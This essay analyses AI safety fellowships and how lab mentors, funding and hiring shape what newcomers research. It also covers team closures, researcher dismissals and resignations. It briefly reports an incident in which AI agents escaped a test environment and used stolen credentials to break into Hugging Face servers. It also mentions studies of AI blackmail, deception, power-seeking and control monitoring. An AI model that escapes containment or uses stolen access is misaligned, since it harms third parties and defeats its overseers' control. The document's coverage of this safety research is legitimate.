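The Residency's latest application round closed on 22 November 2026. Anthropic wants people who have already led ambitious work in other fields, because AI research increasingly depends on the ability to "frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing". Yet residents will work on problems that Anthropic researchers have outlined. Someone who has run a physics laboratory for 20 years may well persuade a mentor that the outline is wrong, but a newcomer is less likely to try. A resident who stays for six weeks may not have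 time to do so.

The frontier models that the Residency promises could be ones already on sale. Anthropic's job posting *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* is more specific about internal tools. From January to May 2027, those fellows will test Claude's reasoning in their own subjects and build tasks to improve it. For example, a philosopher might write difficult ethical cases, and a lawyer might assemble a dataset on AI policy. The work could help Claude give better advice on questions with no single right answer. It also directly improves Anthropic's product, which is one reason to give these fellows tools that most safety fellows don't get.

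Judging by these programmes, access seems to depend on seniority and the company's needs, as well as on how useful the access would be for safety. Anthropic could test whether newcomers would benefit by giving a few safety fellows supervised access to earlier versions of Claude and comparing their research questions with those of fellows who used only public tools.

### Model welfare

AI welfare, the study of whether an AI system can have interests that matter morally, is the clearest case where a company programme may have widened the range of topics. Anthropic's call for applications to its pilot cited research on pain, introspection and moral status, and its 2026 calls listed welfare alongside control and interpretability. One of the cited experiments tested whether models would give up points in a game to avoid a penalty the researchers described as painful.

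An ordinary business would have little reason to encourage research on model welfare, because if customers or governments came to believe that models could suffer, it might have to change how it trains them or limit how people use them. Philosophers have discussed machine minds for decades, but an engineer who wants to run experiments on the subject has few places to do so. The fellowship offers a salary, computing and a mentor, and makes model welfare look like a normal research topic for someone entering the field.

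The programme deserves only limited credit for listing model welfare as a topic, however. The projects Anthropic highlights in its recent calls cover topics such as security, interpretability and misbehaving models, and none is mainly about welfare. The four-month format also favours some welfare questions over others. A fellow could test whether a model consistently avoids abusive conversations, but would find it harder to study whether anyone should build a system that might suffer. That question is as much philosophical as empirical, and an honest answer could threaten the company's business.

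Relying on one company to train researchers in a new field is also risky. As with Nanda's fellows, people who trained with the same few mentors could repeat the same mistakes. Universities and non-profits could reduce that risk by hiring some of them.

### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship in April 2026 as a pilot that would run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows get a monthly stipend, computing support and an OpenAI mentor. They should produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. The pilot is still running, so it has no final results.

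OpenAI's priority areas include safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, protections that work at scale, privacy-preserving safety methods, oversight of AI agents, and misuse that could cause severe harm. This list overlaps with Anthropic's, but it has more on ethics and privacy and does not mention interpretability or welfare. OpenAI also invites social scientists and people who study how humans use computers. Fellows could presumably propose topics that aren't listed. But if the two programmes do pass on company priorities, those priorities will partly differ.

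OpenAI describes its fellows' research as "independent", a word that Anthropic doesn't use for its own fellows' projects. How independent the research is will depend on details missing from the announcement, such as whether fellows can reject a mentor's suggestion or publish results that embarrass the company. The final papers will help show this. If fellows tested OpenAI's own safety claims and sometimes found flaws in them, that would be better evidence of independence than the programme's name.

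OpenAI's fellows can work remotely or at Constellation, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* describes as a non-profit that supports AI safety research. Constellation also hosts Anthropic's fellows in Berkeley, so fellows with mentors at rival companies may meet there. As with the mixed housing at MATS, this could expose them to other views. Constellation also runs Anthropic's application process and answers applicants' questions for OpenAI, so separate programmes can depend on the same people to find and support newcomers.

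OpenAI gives its fellows API credits but no access to its internal systems. They can test how a released model responds to an attack, for example, but they can't inspect one the company is still training. This makes the fellowship a poor replacement for an internal safety team, which could ask for changes to a model before its release or delay the release.

### What happened to Superalignment

As soon as OpenAI announced the programme, the question came up of whether it was replacing the company's in-house safety teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) noted that the announcement came hours after a *New Yorker* investigation into how OpenAI had closed several of those teams. OpenAI can hardly have arranged the dates, workspace and application process in a few hours, so the timing, though awkward, is less relevant to a newcomer than the history of those teams.

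In mid-2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and pledged 20% of its computing power to the problem over four years. That December, it announced $10 million in Superalignment grants for outside researchers, including one-year fellowships worth $150,000 for graduate students. By May 2024, five months after announcing the fellowships, both leaders of the team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left, and OpenAI had dissolved it. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

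OpenAI closed two more teams after that. Its AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. The Mission Alignment team, which The Next Web calls Superalignment's successor, closed in February 2026 after 16 months. These closures show that a team, a budget and a public promise can end long before a newcomer has built a career on them. They don't prove that OpenAI stopped doing safety research, since staff can continue similar work elsewhere in the company.

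Research can outlast a team when the agenda stays with the researcher, as it did with Perez and debate, and with Leike. Leike went to Anthropic, which listed him among the potential mentors for its cohorts starting in May and July 2026. The areas on offer included scalable oversight, a central part of Superalignment's work. A newcomer interested in those questions could therefore still find a mentor, but at a competitor of OpenAI.

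### The October 2026 dismissals

Soon after the fellowship began, OpenAI's relations with its safety researchers were in the news again. On 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni after an internal investigation. They had allegedly shared sensitive information, some of it with an outside AI safety organisation.

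OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired publicly gave their accounts of the dispute, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). On 9 October OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and committed a "breach of trust". It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which a group of its AI agents escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Korbak said talking to METR was part of his job.

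Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also warned that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals was discouraging staff from disagreeing openly about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

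OpenAI did not say what information the researchers had mishandled, and ABC News reports no connection with the fellowship. A company can have good reasons to protect details of a security incident, even from people who want to make its systems safer, but it can also use a confidentiality rule to punish someone whose disclosures are inconvenient. Outsiders can't tell which happened here without seeing the messages and the policies that OpenAI says the researchers broke.

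## Fellowships and streams with fewer lab mentors

Several fellowships have few mentors from frontier developers, which allows a rough test of whether lab mentors are the main reason so many newcomers study interpretability, control and evaluations. If fellows in these programs choose the same topics, lab mentors probably aren't the main reason.

Labs also affect research through what they publish, so a match wouldn't rule out their influence. In spring 2026, Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of the University of California, Berkeley, offered newcomers a project on detecting signs of deception and power-seeking inside a model before it acts. SPAR, the part-time online programme that hosted the project, said it would build on Anthropic's research on agentic misalignment, the blackmail study that Anthropic's own fellows had worked on, so the newcomers had university mentors but a question that came partly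 from a lab.

### What project lists can show

In December 2026, Garg compared fellowship topics using the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal (a nine-week fellowship in London) and AI Safety Camp (a three-month online programme). Garg labelled each project or mentor stream with research themes to see which topics the field was backing new researchers to study. The comparison assumes that a project reveals something about the agenda of the person who proposed it.

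Counting entries is a sensible way to find out what newcomers can work on, but the entries vary a lot in size. SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026, while AI Safety Camp listed 27 for January to April. MATS lists streams, and the whole megastream was a single entry. If every entry counts once, SPAR outweighs AI Safety Camp by about five to one, and the megastream counts for no more than one unpaid online team. Counting fellows would be fairer, and counting their hours fairer still, since MATS fellows work full time.

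Theme labels can also make projects look more alike than they are. MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland* lists both mentors under interpretability, model organisms, red-teaming, safeguards, and scheming and deception, any of which would suit a mentor at Anthropic. But Murfet was a professional mathematician until early 2025, and Hoogland comes from physics. They lead Timaeus, a non-profit that applies singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn, to AI safety. A fellow who spends the summer on that theory learns a very different kind of research from one who spends it trying to break Claude's safeguards, even if both projects count as red-teaming.

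Themes don't show who employs the mentors either, so that needs a separate check. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* lists some mentors' employers and topics. Stefan Heimersheim of FAR.AI offered mechanistic interpretability, and Tyler Tracy of Redwood offered control evaluations in more complicated settings. Both work at non-profits, though someone guessing from their topics would probably have placed them at labs. Siegel, of Google DeepMind, offered a project on whether models' explanations are faithful. Other mentors came from a university, a policy institute and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, with projects on legal safety tests, geopolitical power and biological risks.

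SPAR could allow a cleaner comparison than the four programmes together, because it publishes mentors' employers alongside their themes. If lab and non-lab mentors in the same SPAR round offered similar projects, differences between programmes' applicants or organisers couldn't explain the similarity. This comparison would test what mentors offer, but not whether working with them changes a fellow's interests.

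### AI Safety Camp

At AI Safety Camp, people who want to lead a team propose the projects. Applicants can qualify to lead a research project if they are a year into a PhD or have completed MATS or an earlier camp. Organisers help applicants improve their plans, then judge the revised versions. Successful leads choose their own team members and must spend at least ten hours a week on the project. When the organisers invited proposals for 2026, they had no money for stipends.

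Leads have more freedom than most MATS fellows, but team members join a project that someone else has planned. The skills they need depend on the project. A study of when probes fail required little background, for example, while an activist group wanted people ready to organise their local communities.

The 27 projects for early 2026 had much more varied purposes than the megastream's. Some could fit in more than one row of this table.

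| Main activity | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, campaigning and public communication | 10 | Modelling routes to a treaty that pauses AI; designing a market in permits for large training runs |
| Experiments on AI systems or how people use them | 10 | Testing when probes fail; finding out whether AI agents collude in market games |
| Concepts, theory and design | 6 | Finding the fewest assumptions that would lead to human extinction; designing an AI that aims to increase human power |
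| No description | 1 | |

About 37% of these projects would fit naturally in MATS's Empirical track, whereas about 85% of MATS's offers for summer 2026 went to people who had ticked that track. Projects and offers are different units, but the gap is too big to come only from judgment calls on borderline cases.

The experimental projects, however, would look familiar to a lab mentor. Konstantinos Krampis proposed using AI agents to collect and compare thousands of diagrams of a model's internal steps, made with a public tool based on Anthropic's work. Ihor Kendiukhov wanted to extend the control evaluations of Greenblatt and colleagues by adding several layers of monitoring. AI Safety Camp's list doesn't give the project leads' employers, but few of them are probably lab researchers, given the unpaid ten-hour commitment.

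So newcomers who want to experiment on language models seem to end up with similar topics wherever they train. Programmes differ more in the work that labs have little reason to supervise. An Anthropic employee could mentor a study of probes, but would be an odd choice to mentor a campaign for a permanent ban on superintelligence. AI Safety Camp accepts these projects partly because its organisers want them. They say the programme exists to ensure that future AI is "either reasonably safe or not built at all", and they hope to support more work on slowing AI development. They also help choose and refine the proposals, so the people running a programme still influence what participants study, even when it is independent of labs.

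Teams at the 2025 camp produced papers, datasets, a course on legal liability and public talks. One team gave language models toy worlds governed by randomised scientific laws and found that leading models could work out the laws, though not reliably. Another spent about six weeks testing whether probes could detect deception. According to AI Safety Camp, the probes did about as well as another language model used as a judge, which matched the results of a study Apollo Research was running at the same time. Two groups outside the frontier developers had therefore reached the same question, either independently or from the same earlier work, while Nanda's team was also becoming more interested in probes. This overlap looks more like the result of a common cause than of a lab mentor's influence.

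The camp's independence comes with limited resources. AI Safety Camp budgeted up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing for its next edition, while a single technical fellow at MATS can get several times that every month. Supervision can also be limited. One interpretability project in 2025 listed 23 team members and reported only preliminary results. Someone who chooses the camp over a lab mentor may have more freedom but miss much of the feedback that helps a beginner recognise a bad idea.

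### PIBBSS

PIBBSS recruits researchers from outside AI safety, in fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, economics and political theory, and pairs them with AI safety mentors for three months. It is run by Principles of Intelligence, which was formerly also called PIBBSS. The summer 2026 fellowship in London paid $4,000 a month plus housing support. The first winter fellowship is now running in Cape Town and ends in February 2027.

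Applicants to PIBBSS don't need a project in advance. PIBBSS matches them with mentors and helps them develop one during the interviews, and it should connect alignment with what the fellow already knows. An economist might study how AI agents behave when they compete for the same resources, and would know more about markets than the mentor. The mentor and fellow should therefore influence each other more evenly than in a stream where the mentor is the expert on everything relevant to the project. They still have to agree on what counts as a useful alignment project, and the mentor probably has the stronger opinion about that.

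Even so, some PIBBSS fellows work on the field's most popular topics. PIBBSS counted progress in mechanistic interpretability among the main results of its 2024 fellowship, and one mentor described an output as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp". The organisers thought recruiting more senior fellows had led to more sophisticated and complete research.

Recruiting people from unusual backgrounds doesn't guarantee that they will pursue unusual research. A physicist or neuroscientist may find interpretability attractive because it resembles studying a complicated natural system. The topic also has public tools, open-weight models and an audience, which matter to someone with only three months. All these reasons can apply to a newcomer who has never met a lab employee. Comparing fellows' publications before, during and after the programme, to see whether ideas from their old fields survived,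 would help show whether PIBBSS widens the field.

### The Alignment Research Center and Abram Demski

Mentors outside the labs also run the MATS streams with the most obviously theoretical agendas. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), an account of a two-week visit, describes ARC's reputation as "unusually theoretical and abstract".

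ARC wants fellows with a strong mathematical background. It pairs each fellow with the mentor who best suits their skills and interests, and together they choose a project that also fits ARC's goals. In its summer 2026 listings, MATS promised at least an hour a week with the mentor and said two or three hours was not uncommon. Fellows could expect to spend about a quarter of their time collaborating or learning about other people's research. Most would work on several projects, and some would have several mentors.

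An ARC fellow thus sees more of how a research group works than someone who meets one mentor for an hour a week. But those projects all contribute to the same theory of neural networks. If that theory fails, much of the work could fail too, although the mathematical training would still be useful. A fellow would most likely produce a proof, an algorithm or a small experiment that tests part of the theory. ARC also runs a public White-Box Estimation Challenge, listed in cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), so people can try a problem ARC chose without having a fellowship.

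Demski works on agent foundations, and in particular on when people can justifiably trust AI systems. He offered fellows a weekly hour each plus a two-hour group meeting, and planned to choose topics together with them. He told applicants that their fit would be roughly proportional to:

philosophical skill × mathematical skill

With scores out of ten, someone with a 6 in both would get 36, while someone with a 10 and a 2 would get 20. Demski didn't mean the formula literally, since he said an excellent philosopher with almost no mathematics could still be an acceptable fit. But that person might struggle to prove anything, and an excellent mathematician without philosophy might not see which theorems were worth proving.

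Demski has also taught his agenda at AI Safety Camp. In early 2025, he gave talks on it most weeks and usually met each of his four participants individually every week. All four helped revise his paper on the approach, and two became co-authors. Two were still meeting him regularly when the camp reported its results. This is a clearer case of a mentor passing on an agenda than most of the lab examples, since teaching it was the project's purpose. It doesn't prove that he shaped the participants' interests, because people who signed up for those talks presumably found the subject interesting already.

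Vanessa Kosoy, another theorist who has mentored at MATS, also offered to supervise PIBBSS fellows in summer 2026. Exceptional fellows might get a paid position at CORAL, her research organisation. Independent mentors can therefore have as much influence over a newcomer's next job as lab mentors, although they have far fewer jobs to offer. They may also be as committed to an agenda as a company is to its products. But they have no commercial reason to avoid questions about whether anyone should build more powerful AI.

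### People who move between programmes

Newcomers often take part in more than one programme, so the programmes aren't fully separate groups. Of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other. Thirteen people had gone directly between MATS and SPAR, and nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp. On the governance side, there were 13 links between GovAI and ERA.

Alumni who did both MATS and another fellowship tended to do MATS later. Of the 218 MATS alumni in this group, 33 had done another fellowship first and 15 did one afterwards. ERA showed the reverse, with 8 before and 17 after. The links with SPAR and AI Safety Camp involve at most about a tenth of the MATS alumni.

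Even a small overlap can spread research interests in both directions. Jatin Nainani, who took part in Nanda's sprint, was also on an AI Safety Camp team in early 2025 that studied the errors SAEs make when reproducing the activity of Google's Gemma 2 model. Finishing MATS qualifies someone to lead an AI Safety Camp team, so former fellows can teach a lab mentor's methods in a programme with no lab mentors. But people can change topic when they move. Jazon Szabo had already completed MATS and another technical fellowship when ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* listed him with a project on legitimacy and the threat of authoritarianism.

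Applicants also differ between programmes. SPAR accepted about 20% of people who applied to several of its projects in one recent round, while MATS accepts about 5%. Online programmes suit people who can't move to Berkeley, and unpaid ones are hard for people who need the money. Activists who want to stop AI development will naturally prefer AI Safety Camp. One camp participant commented on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that MATS could not have replaced what they got from the camp in 2022. If programmes attract people with different needs, some of the difference in topics would exist whoever the mentors were.

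Coefficient Giving has funded both MATS and ERA, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund has matched donations to AI Safety Camp. This difference in funding makes the camp a somewhat better comparison for MATS than ERA is, though the funders may still read the same research and trust the same advisers.

### Why so few newcomers do theory

AI Safety Camp has few lab mentors, yet only six of its 27 projects for early 2026 were mainly about concepts, theory or design, and even fewer depended on advanced mathematics. The shortage of theorists must therefore have causes besides lab mentors.

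One possible cause is a shortage of people who can supervise theory. Some of the same people mentor in different programmes, which suggests that the supply is small. Demski has mentored for MATS and AI Safety Camp, and Kosoy for MATS and PIBBSS. However, MATS turned down more than half of the people who applied to mentor in its AI agency track for winter 2024–25, so it could have offered more places in that area.

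Funding may also matter. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a donor who gave $25,000 argued that large AI safety funders had been moving away from agent foundations and interpretability. Such a shift might help explain why theory is scarce, but interpretability has remained common in the programmes described here. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which covers 323 events and 18 research directions up to June 2026, concludes that money and attention rarely align and that one tends to follow the other by years. A fellowship's current project list could therefore reflect grants from several years ago.

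The evidence about jobs is stronger. MATS tells megastream applicants that fellows often go on to places like Anthropic, Redwood and OpenAI. PIBBSS and Iliad, which runs programmes in mathematical alignment, advertised a six-week residency. PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* says the target outcome is for participants to raise philanthropic money to continue, in some cases by starting new groups. This suggests that not many existing groups were ready to hire mathematicians. Labs may therefore discourage theory because they offer so many of the jobs in experimental work, even if no mentor steers a fellow away from theory.

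Theory is also hard to do in a summer. Perez likes his experiments to finish overnight, but proofs can't be scheduled that way. Someone may spend all 12 weeks learning the necessary mathematics and finish with nothing that an employer can easily judge. Demski also wants philosophical and mathematical skill in the same person, which further reduces the number of suitable candidates. These difficulties would remain even if every lab employee stopped mentoring.

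New positions could help show whether a lack of jobs or the difficulty of the work does more to keep newcomers out of theory. Principles of Intelligence and the Fields Institute in Toronto have advertised two-year postdoctoral posts on mathematical foundations for AI. MATS now has a residency of 6 to 24 months for people with their own research agendas. It pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year and takes up to 30 residents a year. If many more newcomers choose theory once they can see jobs in it, the lack of jobs was probably holding them back, but if they still prefer experiments, the work itself is the more likely reason.

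## Where fellows work afterwards and the dispute over lab jobs

A fellow who wants a job in AI safety has about three months to produce something an employer can judge, and this can affect which project they choose. Suppose a fellow could either test a new jailbreak and likely have a paper by August, or study whether safety tests measure the right thing and perhaps have nothing to show for a year. The jailbreak project would give a hiring manager code to read, results to check and a mentor's account of how fast the fellow works. The other project may be more valuable but help the fellow's career less.

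In late 2025, a MATS mentor wrote that fellows' careers benefit most from "legible projects", even when mentors want them to think carefully, and that most of the posters at a recent MATS showcase seemed to report fairly shallow investigations. The mentor had therefore started picking fellows who would be happy to sit and think for the whole programme. Such mentors seem to be rare. One applicant who was new to AI looked for someone to supervise open-ended thinking, but found that most mentors wanted to test a specific hypothesis.

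Fellows also face a deadline before they enter the job market, because they have to apply for the funded extension. About 75% of fellows continue into it, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, but a fellow in week eight doesn't know whether they will be one of them, and so has a reason to finish something presentable.

### What employers ask for

Technical employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 mostly wanted "Iterators", its name for people who quickly run experiments on established agendas. MATS contrasts them with "Connectors", who create new lines of research, and "Amplifiers", who manage projects and help other people's research along. In 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues reported for MATS that safety teams at labs similarly preferred Iterators to Amplifiers. Fellows who watch the job market have therefore had reason for at least two years to get good at carrying out research that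 somebody else has framed.

Employers use fellowships partly as long job interviews, but some told MATS that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. This means that employers often can't tell whether a fellow has research taste or is borrowing a mentor's, even though they are best placed to notice. Some wanted to observe candidates for longer. Others suggested four-week work trials, which would let them see four or five times as many people but would produce less research. Short trials would probably favour familiar projects even more, since four weeks is too short to show that an unusual question was worth asking.

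Employers also wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. They learn little from ordinary academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A common form could help a good fellow whose mentor writes dull letters, but it would also make the mentor's opinion matter more. Whether it encouraged conformity would depend on whether arguing for a different project raised or lowered a fellow's independence score.

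For safety work, labs hire researchers to test new ideas and implementation staff to build those ideas into products. MATS found that labs fill the implementation jobs largely with their own engineers, who already know the company's systems. Fellows have a better chance at research jobs, especially if they have specific expertise, such as in evaluating language models.

Governance employers wanted people who had worked in government and knew things that few lab mentors can teach: which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch and how to accept a partial win.

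Employers expect to need fewer junior people to run experiments within two to five years, because they think AI agents will do more of that work. MATS suggests that training people to set agendas may be worth more to the field than training more people to work on existing ones. But fellows need jobs now, and the employers' forecast is uncertain. When a reader asked how well MATS's 2024 report had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked, though the report's categories still seemed sound. The 2025 findings summarize impressions from 23 conversations, few of them about governance, so they can't show what share of jobs require which skills.

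### What we know about destinations

MATS says in a call for applicants that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and about 10% have co-founded AI safety startups. Another version of the call limits both figures to people who finished before 2025. The limit is sensible because more recent fellows may still have been on extensions, but it excludes several large cohorts.

The 80% figure covers people with very different jobs. An Anthropic employee who audits Claude, a METR employee who checks Anthropic's claims and a civil servant who drafts rules for both would all count. MATS doesn't break the figure down by employer.

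The researcher who compiled the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships estimated that 4.5% of them, or about 30, worked at frontier labs, excluding anyone explicitly on a lab's safety team. This figure is only a rough guide because the researcher worked quickly, partly with AI tools, and had no formal definition of working in AI safety.

| Figure | Whom it covers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
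| About 80% work in AI safety or security | MATS alumni who finished before 2025 | How many of them work at labs |
| About 4.5% work at labs outside safety teams | 647 fellows and alumni of nine fellowships, some of them in governance | How many others work on lab safety teams |
| 3.7% work on AI capabilities | MATS alumni who had answered a survey by 2024 | Where everyone else works |
| 41% could get a job offer from a lab safety team | 56 MATS fellows from winter 2023–24, in their mentors' opinion | How many wanted or received an offer |

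These figures don't show what share of alumni work on lab safety teams. The 80% would be correct whether all of those alumni worked at labs or none did. The 4.5% doesn't narrow the range because it excludes people on lab safety teams and covers a larger group that includes fellowships with few links to labs. The last figure, from MATS's review of that winter, shows that mentors thought many fellows were good enough for lab safety teams, but not where the fellows went.

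The line between safety and capabilities jobs can also be unclear. In an earlier MATS alumni survey, three graduates of the programme said they worked on AI capabilities. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the main stage of training, when a model learns from a vast amount of text. Another described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", which could fit either category. The third worked at a startup incubator on companies meant to improve safety.

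There is better evidence that labs rely on fellowships. Anthropic has hired over a third of its own fellows, and one of its employees has said that its fellowship and MATS are probably the company's main recruiting route for safety roles. But a company can rely heavily on a programme while hiring only a few of its alumni. If Anthropic had hired 40 people from MATS, they could make up a large part of its safety staff but only about 6% of the 631 MATS alumni.

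Even the exact share of fellows who went on to work at labs would not show how much the fellowships affected where they work. About a third of the winter 2023–24 fellows expected to do alignment research even without MATS, and some of them might have reached a lab anyway. As with Anthropic's fellowship, estimating the effect would require comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

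### The 2024 argument about lab jobs

In 2024, MATS asked fellows which organisations they would like to see at a career fair, and their top three were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Akash Wasil, who worked in AI policy, found this striking. He commented on MATS's review of the winter cohort that most fellows could probably do more good at the British or American government's AI safety institute, at METR, or by starting something new.

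Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's leaders, answered that the fellows' choices suited their research subjects. In that cohort, 44% worked on interpretability and 17% on oversight or control, areas where labs had some of the world's best teams. Only 18% worked on evaluations or demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, the natural route to METR or a government institute. He also noted that one could learn little from a survey about a career fair about who wanted to found an organisation.

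Wasil thought people probably both wanted lab jobs because they liked the labs' research and chose that research because they wanted the jobs. He added that MATS had a lot of control over fellows' interests, because it chose the mentors and ran the selection of fellows. He pointed out that ERA was giving two-thirds of its places to governance and technical governance. He wanted MATS's leaders and funders to ask whether the best use of the programme was to prepare people for labs that could already recruit very well.

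I think Wasil was right about the choice of mentors. Kidd's percentages explain why people with those interests would like labs, but the streams offered had helped determine those interests. Kidd partly agreed, saying that fellows' wish to continue their current agendas might be "overdetermined" by how they had been selected. This argument is about selection, though, since MATS could fill a cohort with people who already wanted lab jobs without any mentor changing anyone's mind.

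Kidd's more practical defence was that governance mentors were hard to find. MATS had approached seven for the summer of 2023, and only one was interested. It tried again for the winter of 2023–24, with little success. For the summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programmes, it approached 25 people and heard back from seven more who might mentor, and it had four governance mentors confirmed for summer 2024. The shortage was a fair excuse at the time, but it became a weaker one the following winter, when 15 people applied to mentor in governance and strategy. MATS accepted six of them, so from then on the size of the track was at least partly its own choice.

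Neel Nanda sided with Kidd, while admitting that as a Google DeepMind employee he was "obviously pretty biased". He would have objected if fellows wanted to join teams that make models more capable. But he thought alignment teams at labs did good work and were better places for beginners to learn technical skills, particularly engineering. He also argued that some research needs direct access to frontier models.

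The argument from access applies to fewer jobs than it seems to. The clearest example in MATS's later interviews was building protections into live products, but labs mostly give that work to engineers they already employ. A fellow who gets a research job may still be able to study models before release, which is valuable for auditing them. Access is hardly a reason to join a lab for a project on open-weight models.

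Nanda was also right in 2024 that there were few other places to do mechanistic interpretability. He named Apollo and various academic groups. There are more options now. MATS's mentors for summer 2026 included people from the interpretability company Goodfire, and Joseph Bloom's team at the UK AI Security Institute uses, and may hire for, related skills. An argument that relied on the shortage should therefore be weaker now.

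Nanda's most important claim was that whoever builds artificial general intelligence should have a world-class alignment team. Kidd believed that MATS gave labs stronger applicants, which led them to hire more safety researchers overall. The effect on total hiring depends on how labs decide the size of their teams. If a lab creates a post whenever it finds someone good enough, each strong fellow makes the team bigger. If managers have a fixed number of posts, the fellow replaces the next-best candidate, and the lab gains only the difference between the two. MATS's interviews give some support to the second possibility, because headcount limits had stopped some large organisations from growing even when they could have supervised more people. A beginner may be only slightly better than the next-best candidate.

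### Were fellows at lab streams less committed?

Kidd also rejected the idea that fellows mainly wanted lab jobs for the money or status. In the winter of 2023–24, mentors rated how strongly each fellow was motivated by reducing AI risk. The median was 8 out of 10, and 85% of fellows scored at least 6. A score of 5 meant the fellow might switch to something else if the work became too inconvenient. Another commenter was not reassured, because many of these mentors had chosen to work at labs themselves.

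Kidd then split the results by mentors' employers. Of the fellows who scored 5 or below, 63% had a lab mentor, compared with 27% of those who scored 6 or above. From these numbers we can work out roughly how many fellows had lab mentors:

0.15 × 0.63 + 0.85 × 0.27 ≈ 0.32

So about a third of the rated fellows had mentors from labs. This share measures labs' reach better than a list of mentors does, because it accounts for how many fellows each mentor had. By the same arithmetic, about 29% of fellows with lab mentors scored 5 or below, compared with about 8% of the others.

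Kidd thought lab mentors were probably both stricter markers and more likely to have less committed fellows. The commenter thought strictness explained little of the gap. Working with a lab mentor may also have weakened fellows' commitment, but scores given during the programme can't show whether anyone changed. The numbers are also small. If mentors rated the same 56 fellows whose job prospects they assessed, about eight fellows scored 5 or below and five of those had lab mentors, so changing two or three scores would have altered the result a lot.

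The subject came up again in late 2025, when a commenter who hires for Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, complained that half of MATS fellows could no longer explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd said this was wrong. Someone who had attended two MATS cohorts about two years apart took a position in between, saying that most people in the later one were very concerned about the danger but that they had met several who seemed never to have thought about it.

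Kidd did agree that more mentors now cared mainly about research execution and less about knowledge of AI safety strategy, which he called "a feature, not a bug". The Lightcone commenter suspected that the job market had caused this, because the companies hiring machine-learning researchers have the most money and attract the most applicants. If so, labs could influence who gets into MATS even through mentors who have never worked at one. In 2024, MATS worried that well-meaning people who joined a lab might see their values drift or find it hard to raise an alarm, and it planned a workshop on labs' safety culture in response.

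### Resignations and Bengio's call to leave

In September 2026, a more public argument began about whether people already at labs should stay. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon urged other lab researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions". *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Axios, 2026) reports that he left two months before his equity would have vested and said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation.

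Coxon thought the labs' safety research was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, though he did not dismiss it as fake, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. His view is a serious problem for the case Nanda and Kidd made in 2024, because a former fellow could join a lab, do excellent safety research and still have no effect on how fast the company builds more powerful models.

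Two of the replies came from MATS mentors. Evan Hubinger, the program's first mentor, wrote that Coxon was right about what Anthropic's staff believed, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, a mentor in the megastream, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had no reliable way to align AI, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". In his experience, the most senior employees were the most worried.

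Fellows who work with Hubinger or Marks are therefore unlikely to conclude that labs are handling safety adequately. If these mentors pass on a view about labs, it is more likely to be that someone very worried about AI can reasonably work at one. Neither mentor has to argue for this view, because fellows can infer it from where he works. A study of fellows' project topics alone would not detect this influence.

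Another megastream mentor, Joe Benton, did leave Anthropic's safety team. He joined METR in late August, so at most 13 of the 14 Anthropic mentors listed on MATS's pages still work at the company. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety, and that the public can't insist on restraint without seeing what the companies are doing. Both sides of the 2024 argument could cite him. He gained experience at a lab and took it elsewhere, as Nanda would hope, and he decided that METR was the better place to use it, as Wasil had suggested for fellows.

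Benton says many safety researchers feel trapped, because someone less conscientious may take their place if they leave, and they may take part in enormous harm if they stay. The fear of being replaced is a weaker reason to stay than it sounds. A safety researcher who could easily be replaced by someone almost as good adds little by staying, and so loses little influence by leaving. If the researcher would be hard to replace, staying could do a lot of good, but leaving could also put real pressure on the company. It matters more whether safety staff can change what their company does.

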